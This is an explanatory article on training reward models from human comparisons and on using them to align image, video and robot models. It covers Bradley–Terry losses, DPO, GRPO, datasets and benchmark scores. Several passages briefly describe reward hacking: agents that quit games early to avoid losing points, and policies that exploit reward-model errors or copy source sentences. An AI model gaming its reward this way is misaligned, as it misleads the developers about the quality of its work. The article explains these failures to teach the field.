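# Learning human preferences over images, video and robot behaviour

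## How models learn from human comparisons

Preference-based alignment trains an AI model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. A person compares two answers, two pictures or two recordings of a robot and picks one. Developers train a second model on thousands of these choices to predict what people will pick, then use its predictions to train the first model. The method is best known for its use in language models, especially ChatGPT, but it also applies to other modalities, or forms of output, such as images, video and physical behaviour.

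Researchers applied learning from human comparisons to behaviour before they applied it to language. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made it widely known, using clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language, with 5,000 comparisons for style and 60,000 for summaries. The labellers liked the summaries very much, but the models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb. Models trained on comparisons learn what people choose, which may differ from what they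 would want after a closer look.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error towards a numerical reward, which somebody has to define, and for many tasks nobody can. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough substitute for the right reward can teach the wrong behaviour, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Demonstrations are another option, but they need a person who can do the task well, and a model that imitates a person struggles to do better than that person. Comparisons only require a judge to recognise the better attempt, which people can often do even for tasks they cannot perform themselves.

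### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same request, with a label that records which one the judge preferred. A reward model gives each output a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the labels. This requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

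Here r(A) is the score of output A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. As the gap between the scores widens, the probability that the higher-scoring output is preferred approaches 1 but never reaches it. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, with the difference in points between two players giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

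The training loss is the negative (natural) logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model scores picture A at 1.2 and picture B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 in 100 judges would prefer A. If a judge picks A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge picks B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training changes the scores more.

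The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Two terrible videos can differ in score by as much as two excellent ones, and the label does not distinguish these cases.

The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is wide, but real judges misclick and lose attention at any gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs that the judge could not compare. A slight preference and a strong one still get the same label, so the strength of the preference is lost. When Meta trained its Llama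 2 language model, it tried to recover this information by requiring a larger gap where annotators had reported a stronger preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this method for Llama 3 after the gains had shrunk.

Behaviour needs one addition. A robot's attempt at a task unfolds over many steps, while the judge gives a single verdict on a stretch of it. Christiano and colleagues let the reward model score every step, meaning an observation o together with the action a that the robot took, and defined the score of a clip as the sum:

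r(clip) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ)

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and the logistic function of the difference between two clips' scores gives the probability that the judge prefers the first. If the steps of one clip earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and those of another earn 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, the totals are 1.2 and 0.4, and the first clip wins with probability 0.69. The judge never says which step decided the choice, so the model has to infer this from many clips that share some steps, with only one bit of information from each comparison. Using a plain sum also assumes that the judge doesn't care when the good steps occur in a clip.

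### Judging one output or two

A reward model can be pointwise, scoring one output at a time, or pairwise, comparing two outputs directly. This choice is separate from the form of the labels. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model, for example, is trained on pairs but is pointwise, because it scores each output separately and then subtracts one score from the other.

A judge that sees both outputs at once (pairwise) can make finer distinctions than one that scores each output separately (pointwise). *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, trained one of each on top of the same frozen image-recognition network to compare pictures of vehicles. The pairwise judge predicted 95% of the test preferences, and the pointwise judge predicted 91%. This result covers only one narrow kind of picture, and pairwise judging also has a drawback.

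One drawback is that a model's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the images. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, tested three openly available models on pairs of edited images, showing each pair in both orders. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, reversed its verdict on 25.5% of the pairs. The least consistent model reversed its verdict on 54.7%, more often than if it had chosen at random. Average accuracy hides much of this inconsistency, because a model that reverses its verdict on a pair is still right in one of the two orders.

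Pairwise judging also takes more computation, because training often requires scores for a whole group of outputs to the same request. A pointwise judge needs G evaluations for a group of G, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. For a group of 24, a size that Bai and colleagues used, that is 24 evaluations against 276, or 552 if each pair is judged in both orders.

Pointwise judges score each image separately, so they can give both images in a pair the same score, which leaves no preference between them. When Bai and colleagues had an off-the-shelf model score generated images this way, it tied on 40.9% of the pairs in one benchmark and 56.6% in another. Their trained judge reduced these rates to 12.2% and 20.7%. Its accuracy on the first benchmark is 71.2% if ties are excluded and 68.4% if each tie earns half a point, so comparisons of published accuracies need to account for how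 each work treats ties.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a wider gap between two scores always raises the predicted probability, even when the judge already has the pair in the right order. When Bai and colleagues used that probability to reward a judge that gave marks from 0 to 10, the marks drifted towards the two ends of the scale and no longer showed finer differences. To counter this, they used a reward that stops growing once the gap exceeds a set margin.

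When the raw data are ratings, the builder of a reward model can choose whether to turn them into comparisons. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice mathematically, treating a rating as the sum of a part that depends on the output and a part that depends only on the request. For example, raters might mark down every output for a request they find silly. Subtracting two ratings for the same request cancels the second part, so a model fitted to the differences avoids the error it would cause. When the second part is small, however, subtraction may only make the estimates noisier. For linear reward models, which approach is better depends on how much the outputs for one request differ in the features the model uses.

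### Numbers and written verdicts

Reward models also differ in how they produce a judgement. A discriminative reward model outputs a number directly. To build one, developers typically start with a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, and add a small final layer that outputs a single score. They then train the whole model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

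A generative reward model writes its judgement in words. In the form that Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, describe, the model reads an instruction, the request and both outputs, and then produces the label "A" or "B". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's label:

loss = −log π(human's label | instruction, request, A, B)

Newer versions write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A person can inspect this reasoning, but the model must generate the extra text for every judgement.

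A model can be generative or not, and pairwise or not, in any combination. Many generative judges compare outputs, but *IRPM* (2026) describes one that reads a single output, writes a critique of it and then writes a score.

Evidence is mixed on whether generative or discriminative reward models judge better, though generative ones are currently popular. In the experiments in *GRAM* (2025), discriminative models generalised less well than generative ones to data unlike their training data. Lambert, however, reports that generative judges tend to score lower than established reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Both findings mainly concern text.

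### Putting preferences to work

The model that people ultimately want to improve is the policy: the one that writes, draws or moves. The classic way to improve it is reinforcement learning with the reward model supplying the reward. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because a reward model is only an approximation and the policy will find its mistakes. Reward hacking is the name for raising the learned score without improving what people wanted. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

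maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, which for a single output is β · log(π/π₀). With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward of an output that the policy produces ten times as often as the starting model did. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

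Reinforcement learning also needs a baseline for judging whether a reward is high or low. Older algorithms train another large network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does not need this network. The policy produces several outputs for the same request, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last image more likely and the others less likely. This method suits Bradley–Terry scores, which have no fixed zero, because adding a constant to every score in the group does not change the advantages. Ties matter because the policy learns nothing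 from a group whose outputs all receive the same score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each output y, multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β), and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

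r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for all outputs to one request, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. With A preferred and B rejected, what remains is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the policy doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.63. The correction is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it needs the probability of each output under both models. This is easy to compute for language models but hard for diffusion models, the common kind of image generator.

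Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. It generates N candidates for a request and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This avoids the risks of training the policy, but every request requires generating and scoring N outputs, and the result can be no better than the best candidate the policy generates. Developers can also train the policy on the highest-scoring outputs, a procedure that Lambert calls the field's most basic technique.

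How widely these methods apply depends on how hard it is to produce another sample and how much of it the judge can see. Lambert notes that in the usual language-model setting, an output is a single action and the request stays fixed. But each movement of a robot changes the situation it faces next, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that such learning requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The table compares four cases, using "rollout" to mean one complete attempt at a task by a policy. For the image and video cases, the third column follows Wang and colleagues' pairwise formats.

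| Case | What is judged | What the judge sees | What may be hidden from the judge | What one more sample costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | A text answer to a question about a picture | The question, the picture and two answers | Detail too small to make out; whether the model read the answer off the picture or guessed it | Little: one short run of a VLM |
| Generated images | A picture made from a description | The description and two pictures | What the user had in mind but left out of the description | More: one full run of an image generator |
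| Generated video | A clip made from a description | The description and two clips | Brief faults, especially if a model judges from a few sampled frames | Much more: a run that must produce many consistent frames |
| Robot behaviour | A rollout, or part of one | The instruction and a recording from one or more cameras | Forces, objects outside the view, and what happens after the recording ends | Robot time, somebody to reset the scene, and possible damage; far less in simulation |

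## Judging answers to questions about images and video

A VLM's answer to a question about an image is text, but whether it is correct depends on the image. A reward model for such answers therefore takes the image, the question and an answer as input, and developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry loss. The two answers in a preference pair share the same image and question and differ only in their text, so the reward model can lower its loss by learning which kinds of wording usually win, without using the image.

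The first researchers to train VLMs on preferences mainly wanted to reduce hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a parked motorcycle that nobody is riding. When asked the rider's gender, LLaVA, an early open VLM, answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with extra training answered that he was a man. Part of the problem was that a text-only version of GPT-4 had written LLaVA's 150,000 or so practice conversations from captions and object positions, without access to the pictures. Larger models had the same fault. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people checked the answers of GPT-4V, then the most advanced VLM, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them.

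### Whole answers, corrected segments and single claims

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first VLM successfully trained with human comparisons. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons of whole answers. For each one, a crowdworker saw an image, a conversation and two replies, and chose the reply with fewer hallucinations. If the replies tied, the worker chose the more helpful one.

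The reward model started from the same VLM that it was supposed to correct, and during reinforcement learning it sometimes gave high scores to the policy's hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it text to check claims against, either five human-written captions of the image or written explanations of the right answer. This only works for images that somebody has already described. They also deducted points for wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and for length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model, LLaVA-RLHF, reached 94% of text-only GPT-4's level on a general benchmark, up from 87% for the best earlier method. But human checkers in Yu and colleagues' evaluation for RLHF-V still found hallucinations in 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, against 80.8% for the original LLaVA.

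Yu and colleagues argued against asking people to compare whole answers. A long description usually gets some things right and others wrong, so annotators struggle to say which of two is better, and a single label doesn't show which words led to it. They asked annotators to rewrite the faulty segments instead. The original and the corrected answer then form a preference pair that differs only where the original was wrong. The researchers collected corrections for 1,400 prompts, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments in an answer of 64 words. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

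To use this extra detail they changed DPO, which normally gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same weight. Their version computes the log-probability of an answer as

log π(answer) = (1/N) · [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens)]

where γ is greater than 1 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If γ is 5 and an answer has 80 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrected tokens carry 20% of the weight rather than 5%. In the human evaluation, the share of answers with hallucinated objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a reduction of 34.8%. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Some of this improvement probably has another source, since Yu and colleagues also trained the model on human-labelled questions and stopped cropping the training images, which can cut out the very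 object that a caption mentions.

Corrections are still expensive human work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the annotators with an openly available VLM, and made the job easy enough for it by splitting answers into claims. The procedure has four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question with the same settings, so that they differ in content more than in style.
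2. A language model splits each answer into factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
3. The labelling VLM looks at the image and gives the probability of "yes" and of "no" for each question.
4. An answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable, and the answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one.

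An answer with one rejected claim therefore beats an answer with three, however many correct claims each contains. This rule favours short answers, so Yu and colleagues dropped pairs until the preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same average length. People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting labels. When the same VLM judged whole answers, people agreed with only 66.7% of its labels. Training on those labels helped very little, leaving hallucinated objects in 53.1% of the policy's image descriptions, compared with 20.6% after training on the claim-by-claim labels. The full method, which repeats the labelling as the policy improves, cut this rate from 54.5% to 10.5%. In the human evaluation, which covers all kinds of hallucination, the fall was smaller, from 67.1% to 44.5%, so hallucinated objects seem to be the easiest kind to fix.

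### Where labels come from now

More recent reward models are trained on much larger datasets that include the RLHF-V and RLAIF-V data. Their developers put most of their effort into getting labels from stronger models and discarding bad labels.

*DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that come with a reference answer, because a labelling model that cannot answer a question is a poor judge of other answers to it. For each question, one VLM writes all the candidates, which keeps their style similar. GPT-5.2 then marks the candidates against the reference on six criteria, first all together and later one at a time. The method keeps a pair only if both rounds rank its two answers in the same order. If every candidate is bad, a stronger model writes a better one, and if every candidate is good, the original VLM answers again from a degraded copy of the image.

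They then add five public datasets, including RLAIF-V's, and use their own reward model to find labels that seem wrong. Several VLMs vote on the doubtful pairs, seeing each in both orders. Adding the public data without this cleaning lowered accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark described below, from 79.3% to 74.2%. Adding the cleaned data kept accuracy at 79.3% and raised it on VL-RewardBench from 79.1% to 83.5%.

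Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, pooled 414,200 pairs from seven datasets and had three large VLMs judge them again. They kept the 321,300 pairs on which all three models agreed with the original label. This filter presumably discards some pairs that people judged correctly and the models misjudged, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may carry the models' biases. Their reward model, VL-MDR, gives marks on 21 named dimensions, such as object location, counting and harmful content. It picks the three most relevant to the question and takes a weighted average. For example, an answer with marks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, would score 0.77, and a developer can see which dimension lowered its score. In a controlled comparison on 200,000 pairs, this design predicted 70.8% of the labels in VL-RewardBench, compared with 64.6% for a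 single overall score.

Questions with a checkable answer, such as a geometry problem with a diagram, need no preference labels, because developers can reward the policy for answering correctly. *Residual Visual Credit Optimization* (2026) compares nine such methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 52.6% to 59.2% with plain GRPO and to 66.8% with the best method. A model can still reach the right answer from a false description of the picture, so *Faithful GRPO* (2026) adds a reward for the reasoning. A VLM checks each sentence of it against the image, much as in RLAIF-V. Preference-based reward models remain useful where no answer key exists, as with open-ended descriptions and advice.

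### Reward models that ignore the image

A reward model trained on better labels will not necessarily use the picture. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. The datasets were VLFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4V; POVID, whose rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted; and the human corrections from RLHF-V. Accuracy averaged 91.4% when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, and 68.1% when it came from a different one. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's test set but as low as 47.8% on the others, which is worse than guessing.

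They then removed the images. The table gives accuracy on familiar data, in per cent, with the average loss in points.

| Image in training | Image in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A reward model given only text was almost as accurate as one that was also given the images, because the wording of the answers indicated which one was preferred. In POVID, the inserted errors often added descriptive details irrelevant to the question, so a model could learn to associate such details with bad answers. Length is another clue, since the preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of the RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of the POVID pairs. But length explains only a small part of the result, because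 text-only models stayed nearly as accurate on test sets in which Li and colleagues had balanced the lengths. They also point out that an image contains far more fine detail than a sentence, so patterns in the text are easier to learn and the model learns them first.

To measure how much these shortcuts matter on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model on the same pairs as the ordinary one, but without the images. They tested it on the unfamiliar data and split the test set into pairs it got right, where the text shortcut works, and pairs it got wrong, where the shortcut fails. Although the ordinary model was given the images, its accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on the second group, with a range of 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six tests. Even a model that uses images well should show some gap, because some pairs are hard for any judge, but a gap of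 this size suggests that the ordinary model relied mostly on the text.

The same detector supplies a remedy. Li and colleagues train both models side by side and multiply the ordinary model's loss on each pair by a weight:

weight = text-only loss / (ordinary loss + text-only loss)

Suppose the ordinary model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.6, a loss of 0.51. If the text-only model gives it 0.9, its loss is 0.11 and the weight is 0.17. If the text-only model gives it 0.2, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.76. The second pair counts more than four times as much because the text alone does not settle it. If both models have equally high losses on a pair, perhaps because its label is wrong, the weight is one half. The text-only model is not needed after training, so the method adds no computation to judging.

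Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. The reweighted models still misjudged more than one unfamiliar pair in five on average. Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from a VLM, and GPT-4o marked the chosen answers. On one benchmark, the VLM scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V data, and 44.5 with the reweighted version. The reweighted version beat the ordinary one in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark.

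Text can also sway general-purpose VLMs that developers use as judges without special training. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 of these models whether single answers were correct, varying only the explanation that came with each answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers with no explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification, and 28.6% with a chain of reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain ones. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when given explanations, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and accuracy alone would hide the problem. Explanations made the judges more likely to accept answers, right or wrong, without clearly changing their ability to tell the two apart. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong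 answers when an explanation was present.

*MJ1* (2026) tries to make the judge use the image by having it first write down what it observes there and then check each answer's claims against those observations. Training rewards the judge if its scores follow the answers when their order is swapped. The paper acknowledges that this reward adds nothing to visual grounding when the text alone is enough to compare the answers, so this method too depends on training pairs that can't be judged without the image.

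### What the benchmarks measure

Comparisons between these reward models mostly use two benchmarks. Both consist of preference pairs and measure how often the reward model picks the answer labelled as better. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs in three categories: general requests, hallucination and reasoning. Hallucination is the largest category, so it counts most towards overall accuracy, while macro accuracy weights the three categories equally. Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 public pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering.

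The table gives recent scores in per cent. The scores for DT2IT-MRM and GPT-5.2 come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for VL-MDR from Chen and colleagues. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for its own single-pass model. The linear head comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro | Multimodal RewardBench |
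|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM (8 billion parameters) | 83.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Single-pass model (4 billion) | – | 82.2 | 73.2 |
| VL-MDR (7 billion) | 73.1 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Linear head on a frozen VLM (32 billion) | 72.4 | 64.9 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 70.2 | 67.0 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | – | 70.5 | 82.4 |

Small specialised models lead on VL-RewardBench, where the best score is 83.5%, while a general-purpose model has the best score on Multimodal RewardBench, at 82.4%. GPT-5.2 is several releases behind OpenAI's current models, so the general-purpose scores may well be out of date.

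Small differences in this table mean little, because the same model can get very different scores from different testers. Skywork-VL Reward, an open reward model from 2025, scores 74.4% on Multimodal RewardBench according to Zhang and colleagues and 65.7% according to Chen and colleagues. R1-Reward had a published score of 82.2% on the same benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues measured 53.0% and found that its developers had always placed the preferred answer first.

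A benchmark score can also depend on something the benchmark wasn't meant to measure. Li, Fan and colleagues built their reward models without human preference labels. They took captions from the web, changed a single fact in each, such as the colour of a fence, and trained a small linear layer on top of a frozen VLM to prefer the original. On the safety pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, the version with 2 billion parameters scored 99.8% and the version with 8 billion scored 18.7%. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to answer length rather than safety, because one version happened to favour longer answers and the other shorter ones.

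They also question whether a high benchmark score makes a reward model useful. They trained two versions on different halves of the altered captions, one half with changes that a standard image-text model detects and the other with changes that it misses. The versions scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. They then retrained the linear layer on the policy's own outputs, with labels from automatic checks. This version scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% for the caption-trained version of the same size, but it was better at picking captions. Using it to choose the best of 16 cut the share of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points, while the caption-trained versions brought no improvement. The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other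 kinds of error. Still, a developer who wants to choose among a policy's answers learns more by testing the reward model on those answers than by consulting a benchmark ranking.

### Choosing among several answers

Most benchmarks use pairs, but best-of-N and GRPO work with larger groups. Scoring each answer separately means processing the image or video again every time, which is wasteful because a video usually takes up far more of the input than the answers do. Yang and colleagues put all the answers into one input, with markers between them, and read off a score for each in a single pass. The loss is

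loss = −log [e^r(best) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + … + e^r(N))]

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With four answers that score 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0, the model gives the first a 0.45 probability of being the best, and the loss is 0.79 if it is. For four answers about a video, the single pass was up to 3.9 times as fast as four separate passes. Each answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it, so Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to keep position from affecting the scores.

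Joint scoring raised one base model's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8%. For another base model, the average rose only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and separate scoring did better on some of the pairwise tests. Joint scoring in a single pass also worked better for reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO, its win rate on open-ended questions about images rose from 54.6% to 60.2% using the single-pass model's scores, but only to 55.8% using a reward model that scored answers separately.

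Two new ranking benchmarks directly test how well a model picks the best answer. For each of the 240 questions in the image benchmark, people ranked eight models' answers from best to worst. In the version with four answers per question, the single-pass model picked the top answer 62.5% of the time, and GPT-5 picked it 87.1% of the time. GPT-5 had written some of the answers, so a preference for its own style could have helped it.

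The video benchmark draws on about 94,000 human comparisons of answers from 19 models. The single-pass model picked the best of four answers only 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. GPT-5 scored 50.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.7%, but with 495 questions these differences are well within chance variation. Judging answers about video is hard for every model tested, but the low scores may be partly due to inconsistent labels. The human comparisons were often circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and Yang and colleagues had to delete 22% of the links between answers to get a consistent ranking. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises two other video benchmarks for using answers far shorter than those current models write, and for showing each pair in only one order.

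## Judging generated images

When people compare two generated images, both come from the same prompt (the description that the user typed), whereas two answers about an image share the image and differ in their text. The reward model takes the prompt and a picture, and developers again tend to train it with the Bradley–Terry loss. This also reverses the shortcut, because the model can lower its loss by learning what kind of picture people usually like, without checking the picture against the prompt.

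### What people are asked

Which picture is better depends on how well each one follows the prompt, how realistic and beautiful it looks, and whether it contains anything harmful. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators detailed instructions for weighing these against each other. The annotators rated each picture from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, for "fidelity" (realism and beauty together) and overall. They also ticked boxes for faults such as violent content or distorted bodies, which appeared in 21% of the pictures. Finally, they ranked all the pictures for a prompt from best to worst.

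The criteria often conflict. For example, a picture may follow the prompt closely but give Spider-Man three legs. Under the instructions, fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than a close match to the prompt, unless one picture matches much better and is only slightly worse otherwise. Another team could have chosen the opposite rule and got the opposite label for the same two pictures. A reward model trained on the rankings learns this rule along with the annotators' own preferences, and its single score doesn't show which criterion decided the result. Some benchmarks therefore separate the criteria. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), MJ-Bench has separate preference data for match to the prompt, safety, image quality and social bias.

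### The datasets that set the pattern

Most of these datasets date from 2023, and their accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took real users' prompts, each with four to nine pictures, from a public collection. They hired annotators through a professional company and kept only those who passed a test of agreement with the researchers and with other annotators. In two months they collected 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Annotators agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs, and the researchers agreed among themselves on 71.2%. The trained model predicted 65.1% of the preferences in the test set, compared with 54.8% for CLIP, a general image-text model. Using eight times as many training prompts raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

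Many of the prompts named Western artists, and annotators were told to look up any style they didn't know. Pick-a-Pic, another dataset from 2023, instead collected choices from users of a web application who wrote their own prompts and so knew what they wanted. Its training set of 583,747 comparisons was more than four times the size of ImageReward's. Yet PickScore, the reward model trained on it, predicted only 62.8% of ImageReward's test preferences. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ImageReward did no better in the other direction, predicting 60.9% of the preferences in Pick-a-Pic's test set. Each model had partly learned the tastes of its own group of judges, or patterns specific to its own mix of prompts and images.

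The Human Preference Score (HPS) series also began in 2023. Its third version, HPSv3 (2025), used about 1.3 million pairs. On ImageReward's test set, Su and colleagues measured 65.7% for HPSv2 and 66.8% for HPSv3. HPSv3 scored less than two points higher than ImageReward, despite using nearly ten times as much data.

In RichHF-18K, a dataset Liang and colleagues built in 2023, annotators marked the regions of an image that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, and the words in the prompt that the image didn't reflect. These labels show which part of the output was wrong, as RLHF-V's corrected segments do for written answers.

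### From a picture to a score

The oldest of the common designs comes from CLIP, which has two separate networks. One turns the picture into a list of numbers, or vector, u, and the other turns the prompt into a vector v. The score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

r = s · (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here s is a multiplier that sets the scale. If s is 40 and two pictures have similarities of 0.28 and 0.26, their scores differ by 0.8, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the first a 69% chance of winning. PickScore and HPSv2 keep this design and use preference pairs to adjust the networks. Scoring is fast, but the picture and the prompt are compared only after each has been reduced to a single vector. This can lose much of the prompt's structure, so that "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid" end up with similar vectors. ImageReward starts from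 BLIP, a related model that combines the features of the picture and the text before a small network computes the score.

HPSv3 uses a VLM, which processes the picture and the prompt together. A small layer then turns the VLM's internal vector h for the last token into a score:

r = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. HPSv3 also treats each score as uncertain, with an average and a spread, to allow for inconsistent labels. If the averages differ by 0.8 and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance of winning falls from 69% to about 64%.

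A VLM can also judge images through its ordinary text output. VQAScore is the probability that the VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and it requires no preference training. Other generative judges write an analysis first, which lets them consider each part of the prompt in turn.

### Predicting preferences without reading the picture

Su and colleagues also tested whether reward models can judge how well a picture matches a prompt. Ordinary preference pairs can't show this, because the better match may also be the prettier picture. So they gave each model two descriptions of the same picture, one right and one wrong. A model passes if it gives the right description the higher score. The test items came from eight existing sets of questions about composition, position and counting.

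The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50. The first column is accuracy on ImageReward's test preferences, and the second is the average over all eight visual tests. The last two columns show two of those tests, one on position and one on counting.

| Model | Human preferences | Visual reasoning | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (no preference training) | 57.1 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
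| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 59.5 |
| VQAScore (no preference training) | 56.8 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters, untrained | 55.3 | 85.4 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| The same, trained on preferences | 66.3 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
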